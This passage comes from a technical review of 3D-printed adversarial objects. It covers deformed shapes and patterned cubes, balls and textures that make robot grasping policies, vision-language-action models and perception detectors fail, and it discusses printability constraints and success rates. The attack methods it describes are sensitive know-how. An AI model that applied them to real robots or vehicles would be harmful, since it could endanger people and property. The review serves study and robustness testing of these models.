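The program bends the object by moving control points on a box around it, much like Tang and colleagues' cage-based attack. It needs no gradients because it tries random movements and mostly keeps the ones that lower the total. It starts with widely spaced points for broad changes and halves the spacing after each of five rounds.

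Wang and colleagues tested 20 household objects in simulation and measured the smallest force needed to lift each one if it weighed 1 kg. With a two-finger gripper, the attack raised this force for 14 objects and lowered it for six. The altered toy aeroplane needed 14.6 N, half as much as the original.

### Lead in the prints

The real objects also had to weigh 1 kg, but solid plastic would have been too light. A soup can has a volume of about 350 cm³, so a solid copy in PLA, a common filament plastic, would weigh roughly 430 g. The researchers so hollowed out their prints, split them in half and filled them with lead balls.

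The physical tests used a two-finger gripper on a robot arm to grasp two objects, each in its original and altered shape. The simulated forces in the table are also for a two-finger gripper, but the physical tests used one chosen grasp per object, which may have needed a different force from those simulated.

| Object | Force in the real test | Original print | Altered print | Simulated minimum, original | Simulated minimum, altered |
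|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotion bottle | 30 N | Lifted | Slipped and fell | 27.9 N | 32.8 N |
| Soup can | 20 N | Lifted | Fell | 16.2 N | 32.0 N |

For both objects, the real grip force lies between the simulated minimums for the original and altered versions, so the original should hold and the altered version should slip. The bottle's margins are narrow. If the force needed is inversely proportional to friction, friction 7% lower than in the simulation would have made the original bottle slip too, and friction 9% higher would have let the gripper lift the altered one. The soup can's margins were wider, at 19% lower and 60% higher.

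A print's friction depends on the plastic, the ridges between layers and any support marks under the fingertips. Wang and colleagues do not report measuring it, nor do they report where the centre of mass ended up, which depends mainly on the lead. If the shell weighs 200 g and the lead 800 g, a 1 cm error in the position of the lead's centre moves the whole object's centre of mass by 0.8 cm. The attack moves the centre of mass only slightly, so careless filling could cancel the attack's effect or cause a failure unrelated to the shape.

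Two objects are very little evidence, because two failures out of two would happen 5% of the time even if only 22% of altered objects caused a real grasp to fail. Both objects also came from the 14 for which the simulation had predicted an effect, and the researchers do not report how often they repeated each grasp.

### Small deformations that break a robot policy

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran many more trials in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*. They looked for plausible changes to an object that cause failures in a robot's policy, the model that turns sensor data into movements.

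Their program moves a few chosen vertices, called handles, and keeps others fixed. Each triangle has a small matrix that describes how it should stretch and turn. A solver finds the vertex positions that best fit all the matrices, so the surface around a handle bends smoothly instead of forming a spike. A vision-language model suggests handles from four views of the object. Its suggestions were poor for unusual parts such as USB plugs, so the researchers could choose those handles themselves.

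The program then generates a batch of random deformations and runs the policy on each one in a simulator, from varied starting positions. It keeps the deformations that cause the most failures, varies them and repeats the process. This is a black-box attack, because the attacker needs only the policy's success rate.

On 22 household objects, the worst deformation the search found reduced the success rate of Contact-GraspNet, a model that proposes grasps from point clouds, by an average of 76.3% relative to the original object. Random deformations of handles chosen by a simple geometric rule reduced it by 63.3%. Both figures are for the worst of many shapes tried, so Contact-GraspNet seems fragile to a wide range of deformations, and the more careful search adds only 13 percentage points. With a limit on the handles' average movement, the reduction was 58.3%.

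Some of the deformed plugs would not slice reliably because they had holes or very thin surfaces. Moving a mesh's vertices cannot open holes in it, and the researchers do not explain where the holes came from. The researchers repaired the shapes with CoACD, a program that divides a mesh into roughly convex pieces. The simulator already used such pieces to calculate contact, so unlike most repairs, this one brought the printed plug closer to the shape the attacker had tested.

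Goel and colleagues printed the deformed objects in PLA on a desktop filament printer. They tested two plugs with a policy that inserts plugs into sockets, and they tested a mustard bottle and a screwdriver with Contact-GraspNet.

| Object | Trials per shape | Success with original shape | Success with deformed shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first deformation | 40 | 90% | 22.5% |
| Plug, second deformation | 40 | 90% | 55% |
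| Mustard bottle | 20 | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 20 | 90% | 35% |

In simulation, the policy inserted the two deformed plugs in 25% and 45% of trials, close to the real results. The 95% intervals for the original and deformed shapes do not overlap in any row, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But the table covers only four deformed shapes, and Goel and colleagues do not explain how they chose them from all those they found.

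For the grasping tests, the researchers printed the original bottle and screwdriver in the same plastic as the adversarial versions, which makes the comparison fair without lead weights. They mention no added weight, so the printed bottle was probably much lighter than a full one. The results therefore apply to light plastic objects, and a heavy bottle of the same shape might slip more often.

The plug test, like *AdvGrasp*, is about mechanics more than perception. The insertion policy receives positions instead of images or point clouds, so its input doesn't directly describe the plug's new shape. In one failure the researchers show, the plug turns in the gripper as it touches the socket. They caution that their simulator only approximates contact and friction, and that other tasks may not transfer from simulation as well.

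Further training in simulation largely fixed the problem for the shapes it included. After training on one deformed plug, the policy inserted the printed version in 90% of trials, up from 22.5%. Training a separate copy on the other plug raised success on that plug from 55% to 82.5%. Neither result shows how the policies would handle a new deformation.

### A patterned cube and cylinder

An object's shape matters much less if the attack works through a camera. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (March 2026) attacked a visuomotor policy, which turns camera images directly into arm movements. The policy was supposed to reach for a target object, and the attack used a patterned object to draw the arm towards itself instead.

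The camera was on the robot's wrist, so its view changed as the arm moved. The researchers used expectation over transformation, starting with distant views, where only large blotches of colour are visible, and then adding detail for close ones. The attack had to pull the arm towards the pattern, because otherwise the patterned object soon left the camera's view and the robot recovered. In simulation, the full attack made the robot miss its target in 81.8% of trials, compared with 15.2% for an attack designed only to disrupt its movements.

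The real-world test used a cube and a cylinder in two settings with different targets. Each row of the table covers 30 real trials, and a trial counts as a success if the gripper came within 10 cm of the patterned object.

| Setting | Shape | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cube | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| A | Cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| B | Cube | 72.8% | 50.0% |
| B | Cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% |

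Lee and colleagues name lighting, shadows and printing quality as causes of the gap. Printing is probably not the main cause, since the gap was 3 and 12 points for the two shapes in setting A but about 22 points for both in setting B. They do not describe how they made the objects, so the pattern could be part of a colour print or a printed sheet glued to a plain block. It is also unclear whether they used the same two objects in both settings or made four.

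They report no real trials with an unpatterned cube or cylinder, but the figures in the table are still informative because a robot is unlikely to reach for the wrong object in most trials by accident. Their other measure, how often the robot missed its target, is harder to interpret because a real robot sometimes misses without any attack.

### Tex3D and patterns on the object being handled

The other two studies attacked vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the colours of the object the robot had been told to move, but not its shape.

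The usual simulator for these tasks can't calculate how changing an object's colours affects the robot's movements. Tex3D therefore renders the object separately in software that can, pastes it into the simulator's image and passes the result to the VLA model. It gives more weight to moments when the image changes quickly, such as the start of a grasp. It sets one colour at each vertex and blends the colours in between, which tends to produce smooth patterns that don't need very fine printing.

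In simulation, the attack raised the average failure rate of one model, OpenVLA, from 24.1% to 88.1%. Plain recolouring in red, green, blue or yellow raised the failure rate by at most 8.8 points on any group of tasks, so a general colour cast in the print is unlikely to cause most of the failures.

Chen and colleagues 3D-printed ordinary and adversarial versions of the objects and ran 100 trials per task on a real robot arm. With the adversarial prints, the robot failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials, depending on how far the researchers had shifted the object. In simulated tests with different viewpoints, rotations and positions, the failure rate was about 81% to 88%. With flat adversarial patches, the real arm failed in 41% to 57% of trials.

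The paper's main text doesn't give the number of printed objects or the type of printer. If every task had 100 trials, the 66.8% rate must be an average over at least five tasks. Some of these failures would also have happened with ordinary objects, as they did in the simulation, so the rate overstates the pattern's effect.

### One ball for many tasks

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, made a patterned ball with a 3 cm radius, which the robot does not need to touch. They optimised one pattern to disrupt two VLA models, RDT and Pi0, on many tasks. They did this by making small random changes to the pattern and comparing the robot's behaviour in simulation, without using the models' gradients.

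The researchers 3D-printed a ball and applied the pattern to it, but do not explain how. They then ran five of their 13 simulated tasks on a two-armed robot. The table gives average success on those five tasks. Its simulated figures come from the version without clutter.

| Model | Simulation, no ball | Simulation, with ball | Relative fall | Real, no ball | Real, with ball | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
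| RDT | 58.0% | 26.6% | 54% | 43.2% | 17.6% | 59% |
| Pi0 | 75.8% | 37.2% | 51% | 60.2% | 28.4% | 53% |

Yang and colleagues report that 81% to 82% of the attack's effect carried over to the real robot. They compare drops in success rate in percentage points, which were smaller on the real robot partly because it succeeded less often even without the ball. Relative to success without the ball, the real effect was at least as large as the simulated one.

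However, the real drop was surprisingly uniform, at between 79% and 84% of the simulated one for all ten combinations of task and model. Yang and colleagues do not report the number of real trials, but even with 100 trials behind each real success rate, chance alone would typically move these ratios by 13 to 26 points. The paper does not explain this uniformity, so the real results need an independent repeat before anyone relies on them.

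The researchers also did not test a plain ball, which might distract the robot or get in its way. In simulation, a ball with a pattern optimised only to make the arm's movements jerky reduced success by 8 to 12 points, compared with 31 to 40 for the full attack. The mere presence of a ball therefore probably explains only a small part of the simulated effect, but nobody has checked this on the real robot.

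### What a pattern still requires from the printer

Simple shapes avoid most of the geometric constraints. A cube or cylinder has no thin features, needs no mesh repair and can stand on a flat base. The optimisation never moves a vertex, so it can't introduce self-intersections. Using simple shapes did not obviously weaken the attacks either. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, patterned dog and duck shapes attracted the robot in 60% and 63% of trials, compared with 79% for a bottle. The object can also be small. Yang and colleagues found that a ball with a radius of 3 cm worked better than a larger one, which often extended beyond the camera's view.

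A ball is slightly harder to print than a cube. It touches the print bed at a single point, and its underside is too steep an overhang below the height

$$h = r(1 - \cos 45^\circ) = 30 \times 0.293 \approx 8.8\ \text{mm}$$

About 15% of the ball's surface needs supports under the 45° rule, and these supports can mark the pattern. Printing the ball as two halves with their flat sides down avoids this but leaves a seam.

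A pattern printed on a sheet fits neatly around a cube or cylinder, but to cover a ball the maker has to cut the sheet, stretch a flexible film over the ball or print the ball itself in colour. Resolution is unlikely to be a problem. If Yang and colleagues' 128-pixel-wide pattern goes once around the ball, each pixel is about 1.5 mm wide at the equator.

They also penalised abrupt colour changes, partly to help the pattern survive printing errors. Removing the penalties on the pattern, including this one, changed the simulated drop in success by less than one point, so the smoothness penalty barely weakened the attack. They did not print a rougher pattern for comparison, so it is still unknown whether the penalty helps in print.

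Colour errors still matter, especially for subtle patterns. The faintest Tex3D patterns change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is less than the average error that Sharif and colleagues found in their printed patterns. Shiny highlights on a glossy print could also hide part of a pattern. Tex3D matches the simulator's general and diffuse light but has no term for these highlights.

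Weight and friction matter again if the robot has to pick up the patterned object, as in Tex3D. Ink, varnish or a glued sheet can make a surface more or less slippery, and a light print may behave differently from the product it imitates. The ordinary print used for comparison needs the same weight and finish as the patterned one. Weight and friction don't matter for the patterned cube, cylinder and ball, which only have to be visible.

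In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a flat patch 25 cm square instead of a 3D print. They argue that a surface pattern ties an attack to one object's shape and to how the pattern fits onto it. In simulation, two versions of the patch reduced the average success rate of Pi0 from 93% to 24% and 26%, while a random pattern of the same size reduced it only to 76%. For FastWAM, the model they used to design the patches, the random pattern alone reduced success from 95.5% to 62%, about half of the patches' full effect. They also printed both patches and report that they disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates for the prints.

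Flat patches are easy to make but become less effective when the camera sees them from the side. Lee and colleagues compared a flat pattern with one on a solid object in simulation. From the most favourable angles, the flat pattern attracted the robot in 73% of trials and the solid object in 78%. From the most oblique angles, the rates were 11% and 34%.

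## Ways of building printability into the optimisation

An attacker who changes an object's shape, instead of only adding a pattern, has to keep the new shape printable. The table compares the main options and gives figures for Cao and colleagues' traffic cone where available. All the success rates come from simulation.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it only encourages | Effect on attack success |
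|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | Nothing | Fewer spikes and folds | None at the chosen weight; from 100% to 65% at ten times that weight |
| Limit on vertex movement | The largest possible change | A shape close to one that already prints | 100% with a 2 cm limit, 76% with 0.5 cm |
| Fixed connections between vertices | A watertight mesh stays watertight | Nothing further | No direct test |
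| Smoother shape representation | No detail finer than the representation allows | A shape that is easy to make | Usually weaker with fewer parameters |
| Simulated errors | Nothing | Tolerance of the errors in the simulation | Often needs a larger, more visible change |
| Repair afterwards | Only what the repair tool enforces | Cleaner slicing | From 100% to 90% after mesh simplification |

A penalty does not guarantee that the object can be printed, because the optimiser trades it off against the attack. A spike will remain if it lowers the detector's confidence by more than it raises the smoothness loss.

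A limit on movement can't be outweighed in this way. The TrustFlip attack, from *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026), enforces its limits by projection. If a step takes a vertex 12 cm from its starting point and the limit is 10 cm, the program moves it back to 10 cm before the next step. But the mesh can still fold if the limit is more than half the distance between neighbouring vertices, because neighbours can then swap places.

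TrustFlip also constrains shapes through a Laplacian loss and the number of vertices, since a coarse mesh cannot represent fine detail. The paper takes its successful 1:35 prints as evidence that the constraints keep shapes manufacturable, but no unconstrained shape was printed, so it is unclear whether the constraints were necessary.

Optimising a mesh directly also avoids the errors of rebuilding a surface from points. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) gives this as a reason for optimising a coloured mesh, and describes the result as ready to print. But the mesh can still have thin walls or intersecting faces.

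A smoother representation removes fine detail by giving the optimiser fewer numbers to change. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) uses this approach for patches that hide a person from an infrared detector, building each shape from a sum of waves. The number of terms, $K$, sets how complex the shape can be. A higher $K$ generally strengthened the attack but made the shape harder to optimise and manufacture, so the researchers chose $K = 6$. A shape made from a few waves can still have a neck too narrow to cut or print.

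Simulating errors has mainly helped with colour, as with the adversarial turtle. Attacks that change an object's shape mostly simulate changes in position, viewing angle and sampled points, and leave out shrinkage and the steps between layers. For the traffic cone, simulating changes in position raised the average digital success rate from about 80% to 96% at distances of 5 to 35 m.

Repair has the drawback that it happens after the optimiser has stopped, so the attack cannot adapt to whatever the repair removes.

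### Smooth shapes that print badly

Most shape attacks use smoothness as their main stand-in for printability, but a smooth shape can have walls that are too thin. Suppose a flat panel is 4 mm thick, and an attack moves a patch on the front and the matching patch on the back inwards by 1.9 mm each. The panel is now 0.2 mm thick there, half the width of a line from a common nozzle. All the vertices within each patch have moved together, so the cone's smoothness loss and the curvature are both still zero except around the rim. But a slicer would either skip the thin area or print it too thick, as Henn and colleagues describe.

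Smoothness measures also cannot detect overhangs reliably, because they depend only on the vertices' positions relative to one another and so give a bowl the same score whichever way up it is. A printer can build an upright bowl with steep sides without supports, but the same bowl upside down has a wide ceiling that needs them. Supports can also cause a print to fail, since tall ones may tip over or break.

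Smoothness penalties also miss trapped cavities, because the inner surface of a hollow ball is as smooth as the outer one. A filament printer may need supports under the cavity's ceiling that nobody can remove, and a resin printer can trap liquid inside. Cavities need not be a fault if the designer plans for them. *DensiCrafter* (2025) carves cavities that support themselves during printing, and several of the resulting objects were printed on a standard filament printer.

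A rough or angular shape can also print well. A cube standing on one face needs no supports, although Mesh Attack's version of the Laplacian loss penalises its corners. Smoothness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for printability.

Smoothness penalties can also help with manufacturing methods other than 3D printing. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) smooths a 3D shape with four mesh penalties, including a Laplacian loss. The final product is a flat sticker based on the shape's shadow, and a smoother outline makes the sticker easier to produce.

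Four searches of online preprints found no adversarial-object paper whose optimisation includes a term for overhangs, wall thickness or trapped cavities, though the searches could have missed a term mentioned only in an appendix. Mesh Attack, ε-ISO, MSF-ADV and TrustFlip all rely on smoothness, in some cases combined with a limit on movement. Shrestha and colleagues include "printability" in their optimisation, but they use the word to mean the colours of the inks. Research on designing ordinary objects for 3D printing has gone much further in building printing constraints into the optimisation.

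### Penalties for overhangs and thin walls

An overhang penalty needs to know which way each face points. Let $d$ be the downward component of the face's unit normal, the arrow of length 1 that points straight out of the surface. It is 1 for a face that points straight down, 0 for a vertical wall and negative for a face that points upwards. With the usual 45° rule, a simple penalty for a face of area $A$ is

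$$A \times \max(0,\; d - \cos 45^\circ)^2$$

Suppose a 2 cm² face points 30° away from straight down. Then $d = \cos 30^\circ = 0.866$, and the penalty is $2 \times (0.866 - 0.707)^2 \approx 0.05$.

| Tilt from straight down | $d$ | Penalty for 2 cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.000 | 0.17 |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.05 |
| 35° | 0.819 | 0.025 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0 |
| 90° (vertical wall) | 0 | 0 |

Tilting the face by another 5° halves the penalty, which gives the optimiser a clear gradient for turning it further. A face that points straight down has the highest penalty in the table, but a tiny tilt in any direction hardly changes that penalty because the cosine is flat at its peak. The optimiser can therefore use the gradient to shrink such a face, but not to choose which way to tilt it.

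*Implicit Neural Field-Based Process Planning for Multi-Axis Manufacturing* (2025) uses an equivalent condition on the normals. The team found that its printers could handle overhangs of 45° from the vertical, but set the limit at 43° to leave a margin. The sign in such a condition is easy to get wrong. If the normals point outwards, the inequality that Wu and colleagues give would flag faces that point steeply upwards, the opposite of what they describe.

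The penalty also depends on how the object is oriented on the printer. A thin plate with an area of 2 cm² on each side, tilted 30° from the horizontal, has a penalty of 0.05 from its underside. Turning the plate over doesn't help, because the other side then faces down at the same angle. Tilting it to 45° or more removes the penalty. Standing it on its edge does too, but the plate then touches the bed along only a narrow strip and may fall over.

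Software can compare many orientations and choose one with a small overhanging area. An attacker can do this after the optimisation without weakening the attack, since rotating the file changes where supports leave marks but not the shape itself. Du and colleagues list scarring and sensitivity to orientation among the problems their overhang test is meant to reveal. If the overhang penalty is part of the optimisation, the attacker has to choose an orientation in advance or optimise it along with the shape.

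Wall thickness can have a similar penalty. The program could draw a line from each face through the material to the other side, measure the thickness $t$, and add $A \times \max(0, t_{\min} - t)^2$. With a minimum of 2 mm, a 0.8 mm wall would have nine times the penalty of a 1.6 mm wall of the same area.

*Decoder Generates Manufacturable Structures* (2026) enforces a minimum wall thickness of 2 mm and fills enclosed cavities smaller than 10 mm³. Larger cavities remain and could still trap supports or resin. Each object is represented as a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells, and a grid this coarse can make the thickness rule stricter than intended. For an object 10 cm across, each cell is about 1.6 mm wide, so a wall must be at least two cells thick, or about 3.1 mm, to meet the 2 mm minimum.

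These penalties treat each face or wall separately. A simple overhang penalty would wrongly penalise an object's flat base unless the program exempted faces on the print bed. It would also penalise a horizontal span that can print as a bridge. And it would accept a block with vertical sides on a platform hanging in mid-air, because it cannot check whether the platform is supported.

### An overhang filter

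A filter solves this last problem by working upwards from the print bed. *Graph Neural Network-Based Topology Optimization for Self-Supporting Structures in Additive Manufacturing* (Tabarraei and Bhuiyan, 2025) uses one to design stiff structures, building on an earlier method by Matthijs Langelaar. The program divides a flat design into square elements, each with a density from 0 (empty) to 1 (solid). The optimiser changes a "blueprint", and the filter turns it into a printable version before the program calculates the stiffness.

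Everything in the bottom layer is printable. Higher up, an element can be no denser than the densest of the three elements below it: the one directly underneath and its two neighbours. If $b$ is the element's blueprint density and $E$ is the highest of the three densities below, the printed density is

$$\rho = \min(b, E)$$

Suppose one solid element stands on the bed and the next layer is a bar of five elements centred on it. The filter keeps the middle three and removes the two at the ends. If the third layer is also a bar of five, the filter keeps all of it, because each end has a solid element diagonally below it. The structure can therefore widen by one element per layer on each side, which matches the 45° rule for square elements.

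The exact minimum and maximum have sharp corners where the gradient is undefined, so the program uses smooth versions. The smooth minimum is

$$\rho \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(b + E - \sqrt{(b-E)^2 + \epsilon} + \sqrt{\epsilon}\Big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a solid element with nothing below it ($b = 1$, $E = 0$) gets a printed density of only about 0.005. Adding a little material below raises the printed density by almost the same amount, while changing the floating element itself has almost no effect. So if the structure would benefit from that element, the gradient leads the optimiser to build something underneath it.

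Adding supports after the optimisation works less well than using the filter, because with the filter the optimiser always evaluates a printable version of the design. Tabarraei and Bhuiyan note that an earlier method that added supports afterwards changed the design's weight and made it suboptimal.

The filter deals only with overhangs, not minimum wall thickness. It also needs a regular grid, while most adversarial shape attacks move the vertices of a mesh, so an attack that used it would need to convert its shape to a grid or start with one. With cells 0.4 mm wide, a grid enclosing a small version of the traffic cone, 7.5 cm wide and 15 cm high, would have about 13 million cells.

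### Gradients for steps that have none

Some printing rules have no smooth version, because a printer either deposits material at a point or doesn't, and a part is either connected to the rest of the object or loose. *AcoustiPrint* (Sadhu, Takawale et al., 2026) includes such rules when designing acoustic lenses, shaped pieces of material that focus ultrasound through a patient's skull. Sound passes through the inside of the lens, so added supports would change how the lens works.

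A neural network generates a lens as a grid of densities. Before each sound simulation, the program makes the lens printable by setting every cell to either solid or empty and keeping only the largest supported piece that is connected to the print bed.

The difficulty is that such steps have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. If the program rounds a density of 0.60 up to 1, a change to 0.61 makes no difference, so the optimiser cannot tell whether more material would help. A surrogate gradient gets around this by using the exact step to calculate the result and a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient:

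$$P(\alpha) = S(\alpha) + \mathrm{sg}\big[H(\alpha) - S(\alpha)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the proposed lens, $H$ is the exact printable version and $S$ is the smooth approximation. The operation sg leaves its input unchanged but makes the program treat it as a constant when computing gradients. If $H = 1$ and $S = 0.6$ for one cell, the result is $0.6 + (1 - 0.6) = 1$, which is the printable value, but the gradient is that of $S$.

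The approximation has to reflect whether a cell belongs to the main structure. The program first works down from the top and scores each cell by how much material it supports. It then gives more weight to the strongest columns on the bed and rebuilds the structure upwards from them. A cell that supports a large part of the lens gets a stronger signal than an isolated one.

To test this approach, Sadhu and colleagues compared several ways of training the lens:

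| Pipeline | Lens in the sound simulation | Source of the gradient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Printable | Approximately follows the printing rules | Smooth steps throughout | The study's upper bound, but unsupported islands make it unprintable |
| Near Printable, thresholded | As above, with cells made solid or empty at the end | Smooth steps throughout | Printable, but focuses less strongly than the surrogate version |
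| Printable | Follows the rules exactly | No surrogate | The study's lower bound |
| Surrogate | Follows the rules exactly | Smooth approximation | Strongest focus of all the printable lenses |

The surrogate version also learned to propose lenses that needed few cells removed, about as well as the Printable pipeline did. The researchers plot this comparison without stating the values, so the size of the surrogate's advantage is hard to judge.

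They report that, with a target at the centre of the head, the root-mean-square pressure at the focus was 0.763 for a lens with no printing constraints and 0.680 for the printable one, a loss of 11%. With an off-centre target, the pressures were 0.469 and 0.347, a loss of 26%. These are averages over only three patients. The printable lens was better by another measure. Pressure exceeded half its peak in 46.6% of the central target, compared with 32.5% for the unconstrained lens.

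The constraints mattered because preparing the lenses in the slicer Cura changed the unconstrained lens more than the printable one. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the shapes before and after slicing was 0.99 for the printable lens and 0.84 for the unconstrained lens. For the simulated sound fields, the similarities were 0.998 and 0.83. The study reports no physical print, so it doesn't show how printing errors would affect the focus.

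Researchers who design adversarial objects already use surrogate gradients, but for the detector rather than the printer. Cao and colleagues, for example, had to check whether a grid cell contained any laser points. They used the exact yes-or-no answer to calculate the result and a linear function in its place to calculate the gradient. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* also uses smooth approximations to design its objects, then tests them on the original detectors.

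The measured-ink decals come closest to Sadhu and colleagues' approach, because the program replaces the colours with printable ones before it evaluates the attack. No adversarial-object study found in the searches did the same for shape.

Wu and colleagues used a printing simulation to train their generator without taking the simulation's gradient. For each of 9,840 text prompts, they generated ten shapes and estimated how much support each one needed. They then trained the generator to prefer shapes that needed less support, with a stronger preference required when the difference was larger. The method only needs a score for each finished shape, but building the training data took nearly 100,000 shapes.

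### 3DGAA

*3DGAA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) optimises a vehicle's shape and appearance together to hide it from camera-based detectors. It represents the vehicle by 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds a picture from many small, blurry ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid has 14 adjustable numbers: three for position, three for size, four for rotation, three for colour and one for opacity.

A shape penalty discourages changes in the ellipsoids' position, size and rotation, but the rotation term, as printed in the paper, has no effect. It measures the length of a product of two unit quaternions (sets of four numbers that describe rotations), and that length is always 1. A separate filter removes stray ellipsoids and smooths abrupt differences in size.

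These steps make the rendered vehicle look cleaner, but they don't produce a printable solid. The ellipsoids overlap, can be partly transparent and have no shared surface, so someone would have to build a mesh from them, which carries the same risks as rebuilding one from a point cloud. The penalty also doesn't cover overhangs or wall thickness.

In simulation, the attack reduced the detector's mean average precision from 87.21% to 7.38%. Changing only the shape reduced it to 8.03%, and changing only the appearance to 13.64%. Shape therefore seems to matter more than colour in this attack, but the physical test used only the appearance version. The researchers printed textures on matte wraps and put them on the same miniature vehicle shell, so they never manufactured the altered shapes.

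The table shows average precision, in percent, for photographs of the miniature.

| Wrap | YOLOv5 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75 | 84.17 | 96.25 | 94.58 |
| Random pattern | 80.00 | 76.25 | 87.50 | 82.50 |
| 3DGAA, appearance only | 32.08 | 17.92 | 35.83 | 34.58 |

The random pattern lowered the scores by 8 to 14 points and the optimised one by 60 to 66, so most of the effect came from the optimisation. The optimisation simulated camera noise, lighting, shadows and objects blocking the view, but not printing errors as such. Its random colour changes could vary each channel by 10%, compared with 30% for the adversarial turtle. Without these simulated conditions, the printed texture lowered the detectors' confidence only mildly and was sensitive to the light, though only example photographs show this comparison.

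The paper's measures of "physical realism" do not come from manufactured objects. Three of them compare rendered pictures of the altered vehicle with pictures of the original, so they measure visual similarity. Their values are also strange. For example, the full attack scored 0.495 on peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is normally given in decibels and is well above 20 for similar pictures. On that scale, 0.495 would mean that a typical pixel differed by about 94% of the full brightness range, which is almost the difference between black and white. The researchers may have used another scale, but they do not explain the value.

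A survey of 50 volunteers suggests much greater realism. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the ordinary vehicle 9.6, the full attack 7.9 and the appearance-only version 7.1. But they rated images, and at least those of the full attack must have been renderings, because nobody had built it. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the shape-only version could produce printable objects, but they report no printability check, slicer test or printed example.

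## What printing success rates measure

Success rates in the printed experiments range from 0% to 100%, but they measure different things. A trial can be a photograph, a scanned object or a robot's attempt at a task, and some researchers printed only designs that had already worked in digital tests. In the table, an attack succeeds if the model is wrong, the robot fails, or the robot arm goes to the wrong object. Each digital rate comes from the digital test most similar to the printed one.

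| Attack or object | Prints | How chosen | One trial | Sensor | Target | Digital rate | Printed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle; baseball | 2 | One design each | Photograph | Camera | InceptionV3 | 83% (average of 200 designs) | 82%; 59% |
| TT3D | 20 | Not explained | Video frame | Phone camera | ResNet-101; DenseNet-121 | 89%; 97% | 83%; 82% |
| Nearest-neighbour attack | 10 | Not explained | Print | 3D scanner | PointNet++ | 7% to 50%, depending on the goal | 7 of 10 |
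| GeoA3 | 15 | From designs that passed the digital test | Print | 3D scanner | PointNet | 20% | 11 of 15 |
| Mesh Attack | 15 | At random from designs that passed | Print | 3D scanner | PointNet | 90% | 12 of 15 |
| ε-ISO, averaging | 50 | At random | Not stated | 3D scanner | PointNet | 76% | 72% |
| ε-ISO, worst-case search | 50 | Same objects | Not stated | 3D scanner | PointNet | 83% | 80% |
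| Cube | 1 | Single design | Frame | LiDAR | Apollo 2.5 | – | 107 of 108 |
| Traffic cone | 1 | Single design | Position | LiDAR and phone camera | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | 18 of 20 |
| *AdvGrasp* | 2 | Simulation had predicted an effect | Object | – | Gripper | 14 of 20 | 2 of 2 |
| Deformed plugs | 2 | Not explained | Insertion | – | Insertion policy | 75%; 55% | 78%; 45% |
| Deformed bottle; screwdriver | 2 | Not explained | Grasp | Point clouds | Contact-GraspNet | – | 70%; 65% |
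| Patterned cube and cylinder | 2 or 4 | Two simple shapes | Robot run | Wrist camera | Visuomotor policy | 72% to 76% | 50% to 73% |
| Tex3D | Not stated | Not stated | Robot run | Camera | VLA model | 81% to 88% | 67% to 68% |
| Measured-ink decal | 1 design on 2 toy vehicles | Single design | Pair of photographs | Camera | RetinaNet | 12% | 0 of 21 |

The patterned ball is missing because its results are reported as drops in a robot's success rate. Other studies recorded their prints with a real sensor but gave no success rate for them. They include Cheng and colleagues' study, the HiT-ADV and cage-based attack papers, and *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, which used printed miniatures.

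Later papers often mention these experiments without giving the rates. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), for example, mentions that a network misclassified the turtle as a rifle but doesn't give the rate.

### One object, several success rates

Even for one object, the success rate depends on how researchers define success. Cheng and colleagues measured their attack on the PointPillars detector by the relative fall in average precision. With the same object and recorded scenes, one version of the attack scored 44.26% when they compared the detector's boxes with the true boxes in 3D, but 23.58% when they compared only the boxes' outlines from above.

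The success rate also depends on the mix of test conditions. In simulation, the decal that Shrestha and colleagues optimised for measured inks fooled SegFormer-B0 in 69.1% of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 m up, but in only 3.6% from 50 to 63 m. A test with nine low views for every high one would give an average of about 63%, and the reverse mix would give about 10%. An average over viewpoints is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the rate for each distance and angle.

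### Designs that had already passed a test

GeoA3's success rate is higher in print (73%) than digitally (20%) because Wen and colleagues printed only designs that had passed the resampled-mesh test.

The chance that a new design works from start to finish is

$$P(\text{works}) = P(\text{pass})\,P(\text{works} \mid \text{pass}) + P(\text{fail})\,P(\text{works} \mid \text{fail})$$

where "pass" and "fail" refer to the resampled-mesh test. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues, who developed Mesh Attack, printed a design that had failed. If such designs never work in print, the second product is zero and the estimates are

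$$\text{GeoA3: } 0.1965 \times \tfrac{11}{15} \approx 14\% \qquad \text{Mesh Attack: } 0.9023 \times \tfrac{12}{15} \approx 72\%$$

Both GeoA3 figures are for the extended version of the attack on PointNet, so multiplying them is reasonable. The assumption about failed designs matters more for GeoA3 because many more of its designs fail. If 5% of failed designs worked in print, GeoA3's estimate would rise from 14% to 18%, while Mesh Attack's would rise by half a percentage point.

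Zhang and colleagues drew their 15 designs at random from the successes, while Wen and colleagues write only that they selected theirs. If Wen and colleagues favoured designs that fooled PointNet by a wide margin, 11 of 15 overstates the success rate even for designs that pass the digital test.

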